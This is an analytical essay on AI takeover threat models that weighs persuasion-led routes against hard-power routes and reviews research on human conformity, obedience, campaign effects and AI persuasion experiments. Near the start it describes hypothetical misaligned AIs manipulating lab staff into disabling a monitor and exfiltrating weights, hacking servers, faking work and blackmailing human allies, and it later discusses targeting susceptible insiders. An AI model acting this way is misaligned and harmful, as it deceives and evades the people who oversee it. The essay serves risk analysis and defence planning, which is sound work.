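# Weighing manipulation against hard power in AI takeover planning when human manipulability is uncertain

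## What is being weighed, and why does it turn on how manipulable people are?

A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Researchers worry most about takeover, in which AI systems gain decisive control and people cannot take it back. This has never happened, so anyone trying to prevent it has to prepare for imagined scenarios, which differ widely in how an AI gains control. It might persuade, trick or frighten people into handing over control, or it might break into computers, amass money and build weapons, depending very little on what people think of it.

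Funders, laboratories and governments have limited money, staff and time to prepare for an AI takeover. A laboratory with ten new security posts can assign them to hardening the servers that hold its models, or to studying how its engineers behave after a year of working with a persuasive assistant. Some measures help against both manipulation and hard power, but many do not. How to split the effort depends partly on people's manipulability, meaning how far, how reliably and with what resources an influencer can get them to believe or do what it wants. Nobody has determined this precisely. If people are easy to manipulate, an AI can gain power with few resources and bypass most technical safeguards. That route is mostly closed if people are hard to manipulate, and the money spent guarding it would have done more good elsewhere.

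### Two ways to lose control

In a persuasion-led scenario, people take the decisive steps because the AI has persuaded, deceived or pressured them. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues, 2025) sketches one inside an AI company. An AI assigned to safety research earns the researchers' trust through useful contributions, then asks for broader access to the company's systems, saying this will speed up the safety work. When researchers hesitate to switch off a monitoring protocol, it points to its good record and uses its past conversations with each of them to tailor its appeals. An informal group of staff takes its side, all believing that they are advancing safety. Eventually they let it handle its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), supposedly for an evaluation, and it copies them to a server outside the company without having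 had to break through any security.

In a hard-power scenario, the decisive steps are cyber, physical or economic and do not need people's agreement. Holden Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, uses "defeat" literally, to mean that people are killed, enslaved or forcibly contained, and sets subtle manipulation aside. In his story, companies run huge numbers of AIs because it is profitable. He estimates that the computing power used to train the first human-level system could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year, equivalent to roughly 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The AIs find security holes in the servers they run on and fake ordinary work while using the machines for their own ends. They make money by trading, buy property and more computers, design weapons, and infiltrate other people's equipment until they can disable or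 control most of it.

Most real plans would mix manipulation and hard power. Karnofsky's AIs may also recruit human allies, through deception and blackmail or sincere promises of better treatment later, because a building rented by a human is officially human property and the authorities may never look inside. Plans that rely on manipulation would also draw on hard power. In *Releasing TakeOverBench.com*, PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory announced a tracker of dangerous capabilities that divides takeover into four scenarios and lists the skills each would require. For takeover by persuasion and manipulation, those skills include cyber-offence and self-proliferation, an AI's ability to spread copies of itself.

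The label therefore applies to the decisive steps, not to the whole plan. A rough test is to remove the persuasion and see whether the rest still works. The laboratory story fails without it, while Karnofsky's AIs lose some convenient helpers and fall back on hacking and fakery. So someone who concludes that people are harder to sway than they had thought should become much less worried about the laboratory story but only a little less worried about Karnofsky's.

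### Where the question came from

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom named six "superpowers" that would matter to an AI seeking control, covering both manipulation and hard power. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, lists social manipulation, which would help an AI escape human control and gather support, alongside hacking, economic productivity, technology research, strategizing and intelligence amplification (an AI's improvement of its own intelligence). Bostrom counted a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeded the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. An AI with all six could take either route, so it would hardly need to decide how to divide its effort between them. Weaker and more lopsided systems would face that decision, and the same chapter allows that AIs might have very different profiles of skill.

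Daniel Kokotajlo considered a weaker case in November 2020 in *Persuasion Tools*, which the topic index *AI Persuasion* lists with the subtitle "AI takeover without AGI or agency?" (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do more or less any intellectual task a person can). He suggested that people might lose control of the future to persuasive software before any AI had plans of its own. A year later, in *Risks from AI persuasion*, Beth Barnes (2021) guessed that persuasion, as a problem separate from misaligned systems seeking power, was perhaps ten times smaller than the standard alignment failure. She added that it might be just as reasonable to say that a quarter of the scenarios resembling alignment failure would have a significant society-wide persuasion component, and that almost all would involve some deception. The same beliefs therefore gave persuasion a small or fairly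 large share of the risk depending on how she sorted the scenarios, so anyone comparing rankings of the two risks has to account for how each ranking sorts them.

### Persuasion, manipulation and where the line falls

These terms have no settled definitions. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, uses "persuasion" broadly, for any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does. This includes both rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons, and succeeds only if they survive the person's scrutiny. Manipulation deliberately gets around the person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. The study treats coercion separately because it works by forcibly narrowing a person's options.

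Dassanayake and colleagues nest the terms the opposite way. For them manipulation is the larger category, and it has three parts:

- Incentivisation changes what the target stands to gain or lose, until doing what the AI wants becomes the rational choice. It is inducement when the AI offers something, as with a bribe to an ambitious engineer, and coercion when the AI threatens, as with blackmail over a secret it has pieced together.
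- Persuasion uses argument and rhetoric to change beliefs or values, so that the target acts willingly. The rational kind appeals to reasons that are at least superficially valid; the non-rational kind exploits social, emotional or cognitive biases.
- Deception leads the target to a false belief that drives the behaviour, either explicitly, through false claims, or implicitly, by leaving out the evidence on the other side.

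A single attack will often combine several of these. The taxonomy is broad because it is meant to cover every way an AI could turn an employee. Manipulation in the narrower, more ordinary sense is influence through deception, pressure or exploiting weaknesses, rather than through reasons a person can inspect.

Even the narrower sense of manipulation has no sharp boundary. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) gives the selective use of facts as a case where there may be no clear line between rational and manipulative persuasion, although Dassanayake and colleagues would class much of it as implicit deception. The moral difference between rational and manipulative persuasion matters less to a planner than one might expect. In one of Dassanayake's hypothetical cases, an employee sincerely comes to believe that the AI's welfare matters and requires freedom from the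 company's restrictions. Their paper takes no position on whether an argument for this belief could be sound, but the safeguards fail either way if the employee acts on it.

### Four quantities under one name

People who disagree about manipulability are often talking about different quantities. The one with the most data is the average shift in opinion after a message. Researchers ask a large sample what they think, have an AI argue with some of them, and ask again. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, observe that nearly all the evidence on persuasive chatbots comes from survey experiments in which participants are paid to hold the conversation. The average is useful to anyone worried about a referendum, but it doesn't show how the shift is distributed. An average shift of one point on a 100-point scale could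 mean that everybody moved one point, or that one person in fifty moved fifty points and the rest did not move. That difference matters to someone guarding a dangerous system, even though a pollster can ignore it.

Another factor is the chance of getting someone to act at serious personal risk. Changes in opinion are a poor guide to this. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found no correlation between how far different versions of AI persuasion shifted attitudes and how many petition signatures they won. Even so, signing a petition takes little effort, and the donations used as tests in that paper and in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) were small. An engineer who smuggles out model weights risks a career and possibly prison. Research ethics will prevent experiments from closing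 much of that gap. Akbulut and colleagues note that inducing real harm in an experiment is indefensible, so they had participants stake small bonuses on fictitious investment funds and food supplements.

Security often depends on the most easily manipulated person in a group. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, twice played a confined AI that had to persuade a human "gatekeeper" to release it, using only typed conversation. Both gatekeepers let him out. He called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence" and has kept the conversations secret. His rules gave one gatekeeper sole power over the decision, but he noted that where security is lax, a real AI could escape by persuading "a night janitor with a cellphone".

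Whether manipulation succeeds depends on how many people must give way, as well as on how manipulable each one is. If any of 200 employees can open the door, and each has an independent 1% chance of giving way, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. If the door opens only when three particular employees all agree, and they are just as manipulable, the chance is 0.01³, or one in a million. That second figure is surely too low, since an argument that wins over one colleague may well win over the next. People's positions also matter. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* raises the possibility that an AI able to win over the head of an AI company would not need a mass following, at least at first.

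The remaining quantity is the effect of months of trusted contact. Barnes argued that our ancestors had good reason to become resistant to strangers who wanted something from them, so brief exchanges with an untrusted party should not easily change people's important actions. Friends and spouses probably have much more influence. Existing persuasion is limited by the supply of personal time, which an AI has in abundance. She imagined two such AIs. The first is a companion that, after some months, affects a person's opinions about as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would. The second is an assistant that proves so dependable on everyday matters the person can check that they also trust it on matters they can't check, and let it filter their news. She gave each a 30% chance of being technically possible at least a year before AIs could plan strategically over long periods. She gave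 a 15% chance to an AI that could win a forewarned person's trust just by talking to them. She described all these numbers as "very made-up".

Trials of long-term contact with AI are short compared with a working relationship. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) lasted three weeks and reports that earlier trials lasted three to five. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), 2,028 British adults talked with an AI every weekday for four weeks, and the researchers compared them with people who had a single session. Velez and colleagues gave participants four weeks to get used to a chatbot, which then spent eight weeks covertly persuading them about universal basic income. This moved opinion far less than one open argument did. The result is only indirect evidence about whether an AI colleague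 of two years could talk an engineer into switching off a monitor.

Yet that is close to what a planner needs to know. The AI in the laboratory story needs only a few people with the right access, and it has had months to get to know them. Its chances depend on how easily the most susceptible of them can be manipulated and on how long-standing trust affects them. A survey sample's average response to a ten-minute chat is weak evidence about either. The average matters more if the AI plans to win through elections or a mass movement. Researchers measure it so often because doing so is quick, affordable and harmless.

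Some of the sharpest disagreements about how manipulable people are shrink once the different quantities are separated. The economist Bryan Caplan, quoted in *Levels of superpersuasion*, is confident that no intelligence could compose ten words that would make him kill himself. His claim concerns a very short message, an extreme act and one unwilling man. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that a powerful AI could get most people to do something slightly crazy, such as turning against a longtime adviser on evidence the AI supplies, and that it probably would not need to do more. Caplan could be right about the ten words and still be persuaded to turn against an adviser.

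How manipulable people are remains very uncertain. *Levels of superpersuasion*, an informal post written in a day, ranks possible AIs from one less convincing than a reasonably good salesman to one that can make a listener's body do anything it is capable of. The author would be surprised by anything above an AI that matches history's most charismatic leaders and tailors its appeal to each of a great many people at once. The levels the author considers plausible still range from an AI that almost certainly could not carry out a persuasion-led takeover to one that probably could.

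## How far can people be predicted and steered, judging by research on human influence?

Psychologists and political scientists have studied how people influence one another for decades, and their findings seem to conflict. In laboratory experiments, ordinary adults have given answers they could see were wrong and pressed switches that supposedly gave a stranger dangerous electric shocks. Political campaigns have far more money and practice than experimenters, yet they have changed almost nobody's vote in American general elections.

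### Conformity and obedience

In the best-known test of group pressure, reported in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, Asch (1955) seated a student among six to eight other young men, who took turns to say which of three lines was as long as a fourth. People normally make mistakes on this task less than 1% of the time. The other men were working for Asch, and on 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. Asch tested 123 students, and on those rounds 36.8% of the students' answers matched the group's wrong answer. About a quarter of the students never went along with the group, while some did so nearly every time. In interviews afterwards, some of those who yielded said they had decided that the group must be right, and others said they had not wanted to spoil the results.

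The effect persisted when Franzen and Mader (2023) repeated the test at a Swiss university for *The power of social influence*. The error rate was 33%, and it fell to 25% when participants earned a franc for each correct answer. The planted group also answered political questions. When the group supported more power for trade unions, 72% of participants did too, compared with 29% when the group opposed it. Across five such questions, the average gap was 38 percentage points. However, the questions were mild, participants may rarely have thought about them, and some may have agreed aloud without changing their opinions.

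Conformity also drops sharply when even one other person dissents. Asch's students made mistakes 3.6% of the time when they faced a single opponent and 31.8% of the time when they faced three, and adding more made little difference. One truthful partner cut errors to a quarter of their usual level. Even a dissenter who chose a worse line than the majority did brought errors down to 9%. But when the truthful partner joined the majority halfway through, students yielded about as often as if they had never had a partner.

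In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, run in 1961 and 1962, an experimenter told a volunteer, the "teacher", to give a "learner" a stronger electric shock after each wrong answer, up to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. In the best-known version, 25 of 40 volunteers continued to the end. According to *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014), that was 500 times the rate predicted by psychiatrists who had read the plan for the experiment.

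Milgram ran 23 versions. Haslam and colleagues combined the 21 in which obedience meant going to 450 volts, with 740 participants, and found that 43.6% had done so. The average hides an enormous range:

| Arrangement | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Someone else presses the switch while the volunteer reads the questions | 37 of 40 |
| Standard version, with the learner crying out from another room | 25 of 40 |
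| Experimenter leaves after giving instructions | 9 of 40 |
| Two experimenters give opposite orders | 4 of 20 |
| Learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 |
| Two fellow teachers refuse to go on | 4 of 40 |
| Volunteer chooses the shock level | 1 of 40 |

In Milgram's obedience experiments, people from the same population almost all obeyed or almost all refused, depending on how he set up the experiment. Explicit orders mattered most for obedience in Haslam and colleagues' statistical model, followed by whether others in the teacher role refused.

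Researchers still disagree about what the volunteers thought they were doing. PsyPost's *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments casts doubts on his claims* (2019) describes recordings of 91 conversations straight after the sessions, in which most of the volunteers who had obeyed explained that they had not believed the learner was really being harmed, though they had an obvious motive to say so. Another theory is that people will do bad things that they think serve a good cause, in this case science. *New analysis suggests most Milgram participants realised the “obedience experiments” were not* (Jarrett, 2017) calls this theory, known as "engaged followership", the most prominent at the time. It implies that people who identify more with the experimenter should obey more, but *The effect of experimenter identification on (dis)obedience and its mechanisms* notes that researchers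 have not always been able to replicate this.

*Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) describes an analysis that further complicates the theory. David Kaposi and David Sumeghy listened to 136 of Milgram's session tapes and found that no fully obedient volunteer carried out the whole memory test as instructed. These volunteers broke its rules in 48.4% of shock sequences, often by reading out the next question over the learner's screams, and the experimenter rarely corrected them. Volunteers who eventually quit had broken the rules in 30.6% of sequences. If the obedient volunteers were devoted to the science, they should have followed the rules more carefully, though the tapes cannot show whether they were panicking, forgetful or trying to get it over with.

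Lönnqvist (2026), in *Manufacturing Pessimism*, argues that textbooks and journals favour bleak findings of this kind and play down how many people resisted. In three introductory textbooks he counted roughly four times as many pages on topics such as conformity, prejudice and aggression as on helping and cooperation. This is a good reason not to read Milgram as proof that most people will do anything they are told. It is less reassuring for someone guarding an AI laboratory, because a person can still be led to do harm by believing an action is harmless or good for science. An AI could try to give an engineer that impression about copying a file.

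### Small requests that lead to larger ones

Salespeople and charities have long used sequences of requests, which have modest average effects. In the foot-in-the-door technique, the requester asks for a small favour first so that the person is more likely to agree to a larger one. *Fifteen Years of Foot-in-the-Door Research* (Beaman, Cole and colleagues, 1983) found a small average effect, and nearly half of the studies it reviewed showed no effect or an effect in the wrong direction. Later reviews found a correlation of about 0.17 between using the technique and getting a yes.

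When around half of people would agree anyway, that correlation of 0.17 means that roughly 17 more people in every hundred say yes, even though the technique explains only about 3% of the variation in compliance (the correlation squared). For example, Genschow, Westfal and colleagues (2021), in *Does Social Psychology Persist Over Half a Century?*, found that the door-in-the-face technique, which opens with an outrageous request and retreats to a reasonable one, raised agreement from 34% to 51%. But Feeley, Anker and Aloe (2012), in *The Door-in-the-Face Persuasive Message Strategy*, pooled 35 years of studies and found no statistically reliable effect on whether people carried out what they had agreed to.

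### Campaigns that change almost nobody's vote

Field experiments on elections measure what people do later. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled 40 earlier experiments and added nine of their own, run with a national door-to-door canvassing organisation. Voters were chosen at random to receive a mailing, call or visit. The best estimate was that this contact had zero effect on whom Americans vote for in a general election. Kalla and Broockman guessed that television and online advertising also had zero effect, but they had less evidence for this. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The Small Effects of Political Advertising are Small Regardless of Context*, showed 49 advertisements to about 34,000 people. On average, an advertisement moved a candidate's rating by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale.

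Contacting voters many months before an election often shifted opinion when researchers measured it immediately, but the shift faded before election day, and the same approach usually stopped working as the election drew near. Campaigns could also persuade people in primaries and ballot measures, where voters have no party label to guide them. Kalla and Broockman argue that persuasion rarely works late in a general election because voters have by then heard both sides and retained what they care to, and party loyalty settles most of the rest.

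Milgram's results are compatible with the campaigners' failures because the conditions were so different. Milgram's volunteer was alone with an authority who told him what to do next. He had no time to think it over, and the researchers recorded his response immediately. A voter hears rival arguments for months, talks to friends, and votes in private long after the canvasser has left. Changing these conditions changed the results in both settings. Obedience fell from 63% to 10% when two peers refused, and canvassing worked where there was no party label.

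So the same people may be easy to steer in one setting and very hard in another. An AI trying to win over an electorate would face much the same obstacles as a political campaign. An AI that writes an engineer's briefings, summarises her colleagues' messages and is present when she makes the decision could recreate some of Milgram's conditions, but it would still have to deal with any colleague who thinks the request is odd.

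### Vigilance, fraud and cults

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier (2020), in *Not Born Yesterday*, takes the campaign results as typical. He argues that communication could have evolved only if listeners benefited from it, which they wouldn't have if they were easy to mislead. People therefore check a claim against what they already believe, look for flaws in the argument, and weigh the speaker's competence and motives. If something disrupts this checking, Mercier expects them to become more stubborn, not more gullible. He thinks false beliefs spread mostly when they suit people and do them little harm. For example, many Americans said they believed that a Washington pizzeria was hiding a child-abuse ring, but hardly any of them acted as though children were in danger. One man did go there with a rifle, and security planners have to consider people like him, even though he barely affects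 Mercier's case about people in general.

Fraud is the most obvious evidence on the other side. Americans reported losing more than $12.5 billion to it in 2024, according to the US Federal Trade Commission. But losses can be this large even if most people are wary, because fraudsters need only a gullible minority. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Cormac Herley (2012) pointed out that sending a million emails takes little effort, while corresponding with everyone who answers takes a lot. An absurd story puts off all but the most credulous, who are the only ones worth the fraudster's time. This suggests that an AI that can correspond with everyone with almost no effort has less reason to give up on the moderately sceptical.

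The research on whether cults can "brainwash" people is weak. Robert Lifton based his influential criteria for "thought reform" on interviews with 25 Westerners and 15 Chinese who had been through it, with no comparison group. Steven Hassan tested his popular checklist of cult control in a 2020 dissertation on about 700 people, mainly former Mormons and Jehovah's Witnesses who had contacted cult-awareness organisations. Such people are likely to remember their experience as controlling. In 1987 a board of the American Psychological Association declined to endorse a report on coercive persuasion because the report lacked scientific rigour.

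Better evidence comes from Eileen Barker's *The Making of a Moonie* (1984), which followed recruits to the Unification Church. About nine in ten people who attended its residential workshops did not join, and most of those who did join left within a couple of years. A method that overrode the will would presumably have won and kept more people, especially since those who came were already curious. But someone who needs only one insider could manage with a far lower success rate, and a year or two of loyalty might be long enough.

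### How well can anyone predict an individual?

An influencer would want to identify the few susceptible people in advance, but attempts to forecast individual lives have gone badly. *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest in which 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for children at age 15, including their school grades and whether their family had been evicted. The teams had data on more than 4,000 American families, with almost 13,000 variables covering each child's life from birth to age nine.

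The organisers scored each entry by comparing its errors with those of someone who guesses the average for everybody:

R² = 1 − (the model's squared error ÷ the squared error of guessing the average)

A perfect model scores 1 and a useless one scores 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. They did only slightly better than a simple model using four variables chosen by an expert. More data of the same kind might not have helped, because surveys may never record much of what changes a life, such as an accident or a generous neighbour.

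Predicting a single choice or survey answer is easier. *A Foundation Model to Predict and Capture Human Cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a language model trained on more than ten million choices that some 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. In almost every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data more accurately than specialised psychological models did.

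Critics soon questioned what Centaur had learned. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Hanbo Xie and Jian-Qiao Zhu (2025) removed the task description and left the model only a person's earlier choices. The model still predicted well on several tasks. A forecaster can exploit people's tendency to repeat themselves, but that tendency does not show what they would do if someone changed the situation.

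Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, recorded two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans and had a language model answer a long social survey as each of them. The simulations matched people's real answers about 69% of the time. When participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers about 81% of the time, so the simulations were 85% as accurate as the participants themselves. Simulations given only basic facts such as age, sex and race reached 71% on the same scale, so much of the accuracy did not depend on the interview.

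A harder test gave weaker results. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Further Opportunities*, Peng, Toubia and colleagues (2025) built simulations from people's answers to hundreds of questions and tested them on 19 new studies. The correlation between a person's answers and their simulation's answers averaged only about 0.2. These systems may well improve, but so far they are much better at reproducing familiar survey answers than at predicting what a particular person will do in a new situation.

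### Why a forecast does not give control

Suppose that someone could predict people well. The forecast would give the chance that a person with known characteristics *x* takes some action if nothing is done to change it. Anyone who wants to steer that person needs a different quantity, the effect of intervening:

effect for people like *x* = chance of the action with the intervention − chance without it

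A party may be 95% sure how a loyal supporter will vote but have no way to change that vote. An undecided voter is harder to predict and perhaps easier to influence. To learn whether an intervention changes behavior, the influencer has to experiment on groups of similar people, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without it at the same moment. These groups must be large if the effect is small. For example, if half of people take an action anyway, detecting a change of two percentage points takes about 9,800 people in each group, by the usual statistical standards (a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of finding a real effect). Advertisers and large platforms can run experiments of that size. An AI trying to influence the few hundred staff of one laboratory would have to rely on results from other people, which might not apply to the staff.

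Experiments of this kind do sometimes help campaigns find persuadable voters. In their briefing *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading* (2017), Kalla and Broockman found that this took far more than applying "big data". The canvassing organisation they worked with ran large experiments early in the campaign, looked for groups that responded, and concentrated on them. In one state, according to the briefing, this won 5.6 more votes per hundred conversations than choosing voters by polling, experience and intuition. The approach found such groups only in some elections, and only a well-funded organisation could attempt it.

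Besides knowing what works, an influencer has to reach the person, who must open the message, read it and give some weight to its source. A canvasser may find nobody at home, and an AI with an argument that would persuade a security officer cannot use it if she never talks to the AI. This problem is largely solved for an AI assistant that people already use all day, which is one reason AI inside an organisation is more worrying than AI outside it.

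People also adapt. They discuss what they have heard, notice that someone wants something from them, and listen to opponents who have good reason to warn them. Even when nobody has exposed a trick, an effect can fade quickly, as the effects of early campaign contact do. An influencer who needs one irreversible act can get it before any of this happens, but one who needs lasting loyalty has to find new methods faster than people learn to resist the old ones.

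However, someone who controls a situation can sway a good share of the people in it without knowing which ones will give way. Franzen and Mader measured their participants' intelligence, self-esteem, need for approval and five broad personality traits. Only openness to experience was clearly linked to conformity, yet group pressure still changed a third of their answers. Milgram could not have predicted which of his volunteers would obey either.

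### The claim that behavioural data has already cracked the mind

An argument that circulated among people concerned with AI safety in 2023 goes much further than any of this evidence. The claim is that technology companies and intelligence agencies can probably already steer human thought using data on the behaviour of billions of people. Even without a theory of psychology, they could use a "multi-armed bandit" algorithm, which tries many options and shifts towards whichever works best, to search for combinations of posts that push people in a chosen direction. The main example is the "clown attack", in which people keep seeing an idea voiced by low-status people until they are too embarrassed to consider it. The argument's author was more than 90% confident that human brains are highly vulnerable to this, and at least 70% confident that clown attacks are common and that governments or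 intelligence agencies use them deliberately.

Parts of this argument are plausible. Asch's students show how much people dislike standing out, and the canvassers' experiments show that trial and error can find responsive groups that intuition misses. But campaigns have had strong incentives and plenty of personal data, and their average effect on votes in general elections is still about zero. The argument also relies on collecting more behavioural data, and thousands of extra variables improved the Fragile Families teams' predictions very little, though those variables came from surveys rather than from records of every pause and scroll on millions of phones.

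In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) switched consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the usual algorithmic feed to a chronological one for three months around the 2020 US election. The users spent much less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of posts, but their political attitudes did not change measurably. The algorithmic feed was designed to hold attention rather than change opinions, so the experiment does not rule out that a feed built for persuasion would affect attitudes more.

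Supporters of the argument can reply that the effective systems are secret. Secrecy would explain the lack of public evidence, but so would the absence of such systems, and supporters' demand that sceptics prove our minds are safe does not help show which explanation is right. Bandit algorithms also need an outcome that occurs often and shows up quickly, such as a click or a purchase. A lasting change of political belief is slower and harder to measure. An engineer may face the decision to switch off a monitor only once, and a failed attempt to influence it could alert the whole laboratory.

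## What do experiments with AI persuaders show?

Researchers can study an AI persuader under more controlled conditions than a campaign or a cult, because they can give it the same instructions in every conversation, assign people to it at random, and put a human in its place for comparison. Much of this work comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), whose *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) reviews two years of it, covering dozens of studies with more than 80,000 participants. In a short typed conversation, AI now changes opinions more than expert humans do. It can also get people to sign petitions and give away small sums.

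### AI against expert humans

The most demanding comparison is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals on a 100-point scale, chatted by text with a persuader, usually for about 14 minutes, and then gave a new rating. Software randomly assigned each participant an AI or a human persuader, and participants weren't told which. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to select favorable results afterwards.

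The researchers tried hard to find people who could persuade better than the AI. They began with ordinary crowd workers, then held a four-round tournament among 1,154 others and invited back roughly the best tenth. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid research time. Finally, they recruited professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations with potential supporters. Everyone except the ordinary crowd workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

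| Human persuaders | Average shift they caused, in points | AI's lead over them, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary crowd workers | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| 87 tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

The AIs, which included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, moved opinion by about 13 points on average. Even the debaters moved it only about two-thirds as far. The researchers also estimated individual effects for 275 human persuaders from the first two experiments, and the largest was four points below the AI average.

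The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters for eight hours. The debaters could talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their conversations had shifted the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. The AI's lead, measured separately within each experiment, shrank from 6.0 points before coaching to 4.1 afterwards. The debaters improved by about one point, which was small enough to be due to chance.

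Slowing the AI down worked much better. It normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the difference between it and the coached debaters was 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6). Its usual lead therefore seems to come from how much it can write in the time available, with little sign that it had found a hidden weakness in people's minds.

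The unrestricted AI wrote more and made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the restricted one. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. This does not establish why claims help. Each one might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular reader, or the length of the list might impress readers.

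The AI's claims did not have to be true to persuade people. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasiveness less well than the total number of claims, and participants' suspicion that the AI had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they read was false. The checking that Mercier describes helps little with an unfamiliar statistic about asylum or taxation. Participants also had little chance to consult anyone else before giving their new rating, unlike the voters in Kalla and Broockman's field experiments.

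### Why earlier studies found a tie

Older research found no such lead. Hölbling and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled studies that directly compared AI with human persuaders. The result was nearly a tie, with a difference of 0.02 standard deviations in the AI's favour and an interval from −0.048 to 0.093. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, notes that the analysis included only seven studies and that research before mid-2026 used models from 2024 and 2025.

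Newer models may explain some of the change, and the format probably matters too. An AI limited to one message, or to messages about as long as a person's, loses most of the advantage that the debaters could not overcome. It could tie with human persuaders under those limits and still clearly outperform them in an unrestricted conversation.

AI has also compared well with political advertising. *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, published in *Nature* in 2025, tested chatbots on people's opinions of political candidates. According to The Star's *AI is getting dangerously good at political persuasion* (2025), the chatbots were about ten times as effective as television advertisements and other traditional media. But advertisements have little effect. Ten times the average effect that Coppock and his colleagues measured would be only half a point on a five-point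 scale. And when nobody is paying people to talk to a chatbot, they can ignore it as easily as an advertisement.

### From opinions to actions

In the fourth experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 professional canvassers. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for that charity over seven years. Compared with a non-political chat, the AI, Claude Opus 4.6, raised average donations by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence, a difference of 14.7 pence (interval 11.3 to 18.1).

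That makes the AI more than three times as effective, but it is much more certain that the AI did better than that it did so by this ratio. The canvassers' true effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, and if it was near the top of that range, the AI was only about twice as effective. Linch objects that donations of a fraction of a pound may reveal little about real giving. The canvassers were also typing, and might have done better in person or on the phone.

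Hackenburg and colleagues had AIs talk to British adults about real petitions on subjects such as nuclear weapons, child poverty and the treatment of pigs. Signing cost no money, but people had to enter their name and email address on a separate page. The conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers* (Faisal, 2026) gives the shares in the second experiment as about 21% without persuasion and 40% with it.

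The AI had much less effect when the action took effort. In the first petition experiment, participants could raise money for the organisation behind the petition by clicking a button up to 100 times. A persuasive conversation added 2.3 clicks on average, but this effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out the child poverty petition.

The second petition experiment compared eight strategies. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions, but it raised signing the least, by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and letting the AI combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7. Opinions changed most among people who did not already support the cause, but most of the extra signatures came from people who did. So an AI might be able to gain an accomplice without converting anyone,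 by finding an employee who already had doubts about the company and helping them act on those doubts.

The finding that effects on attitudes and actions are unrelated is uncertain. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 versions of the AI persuader and 0.18 across the eight strategies. With so few points, the usual formula gives a confidence interval of roughly −0.5 to 0.5 for the versions and an even wider one for the strategies, so a moderate relationship could easily exist. The experiments do support the more cautious conclusion that nobody can safely infer from a shift in opinion how many people will act.

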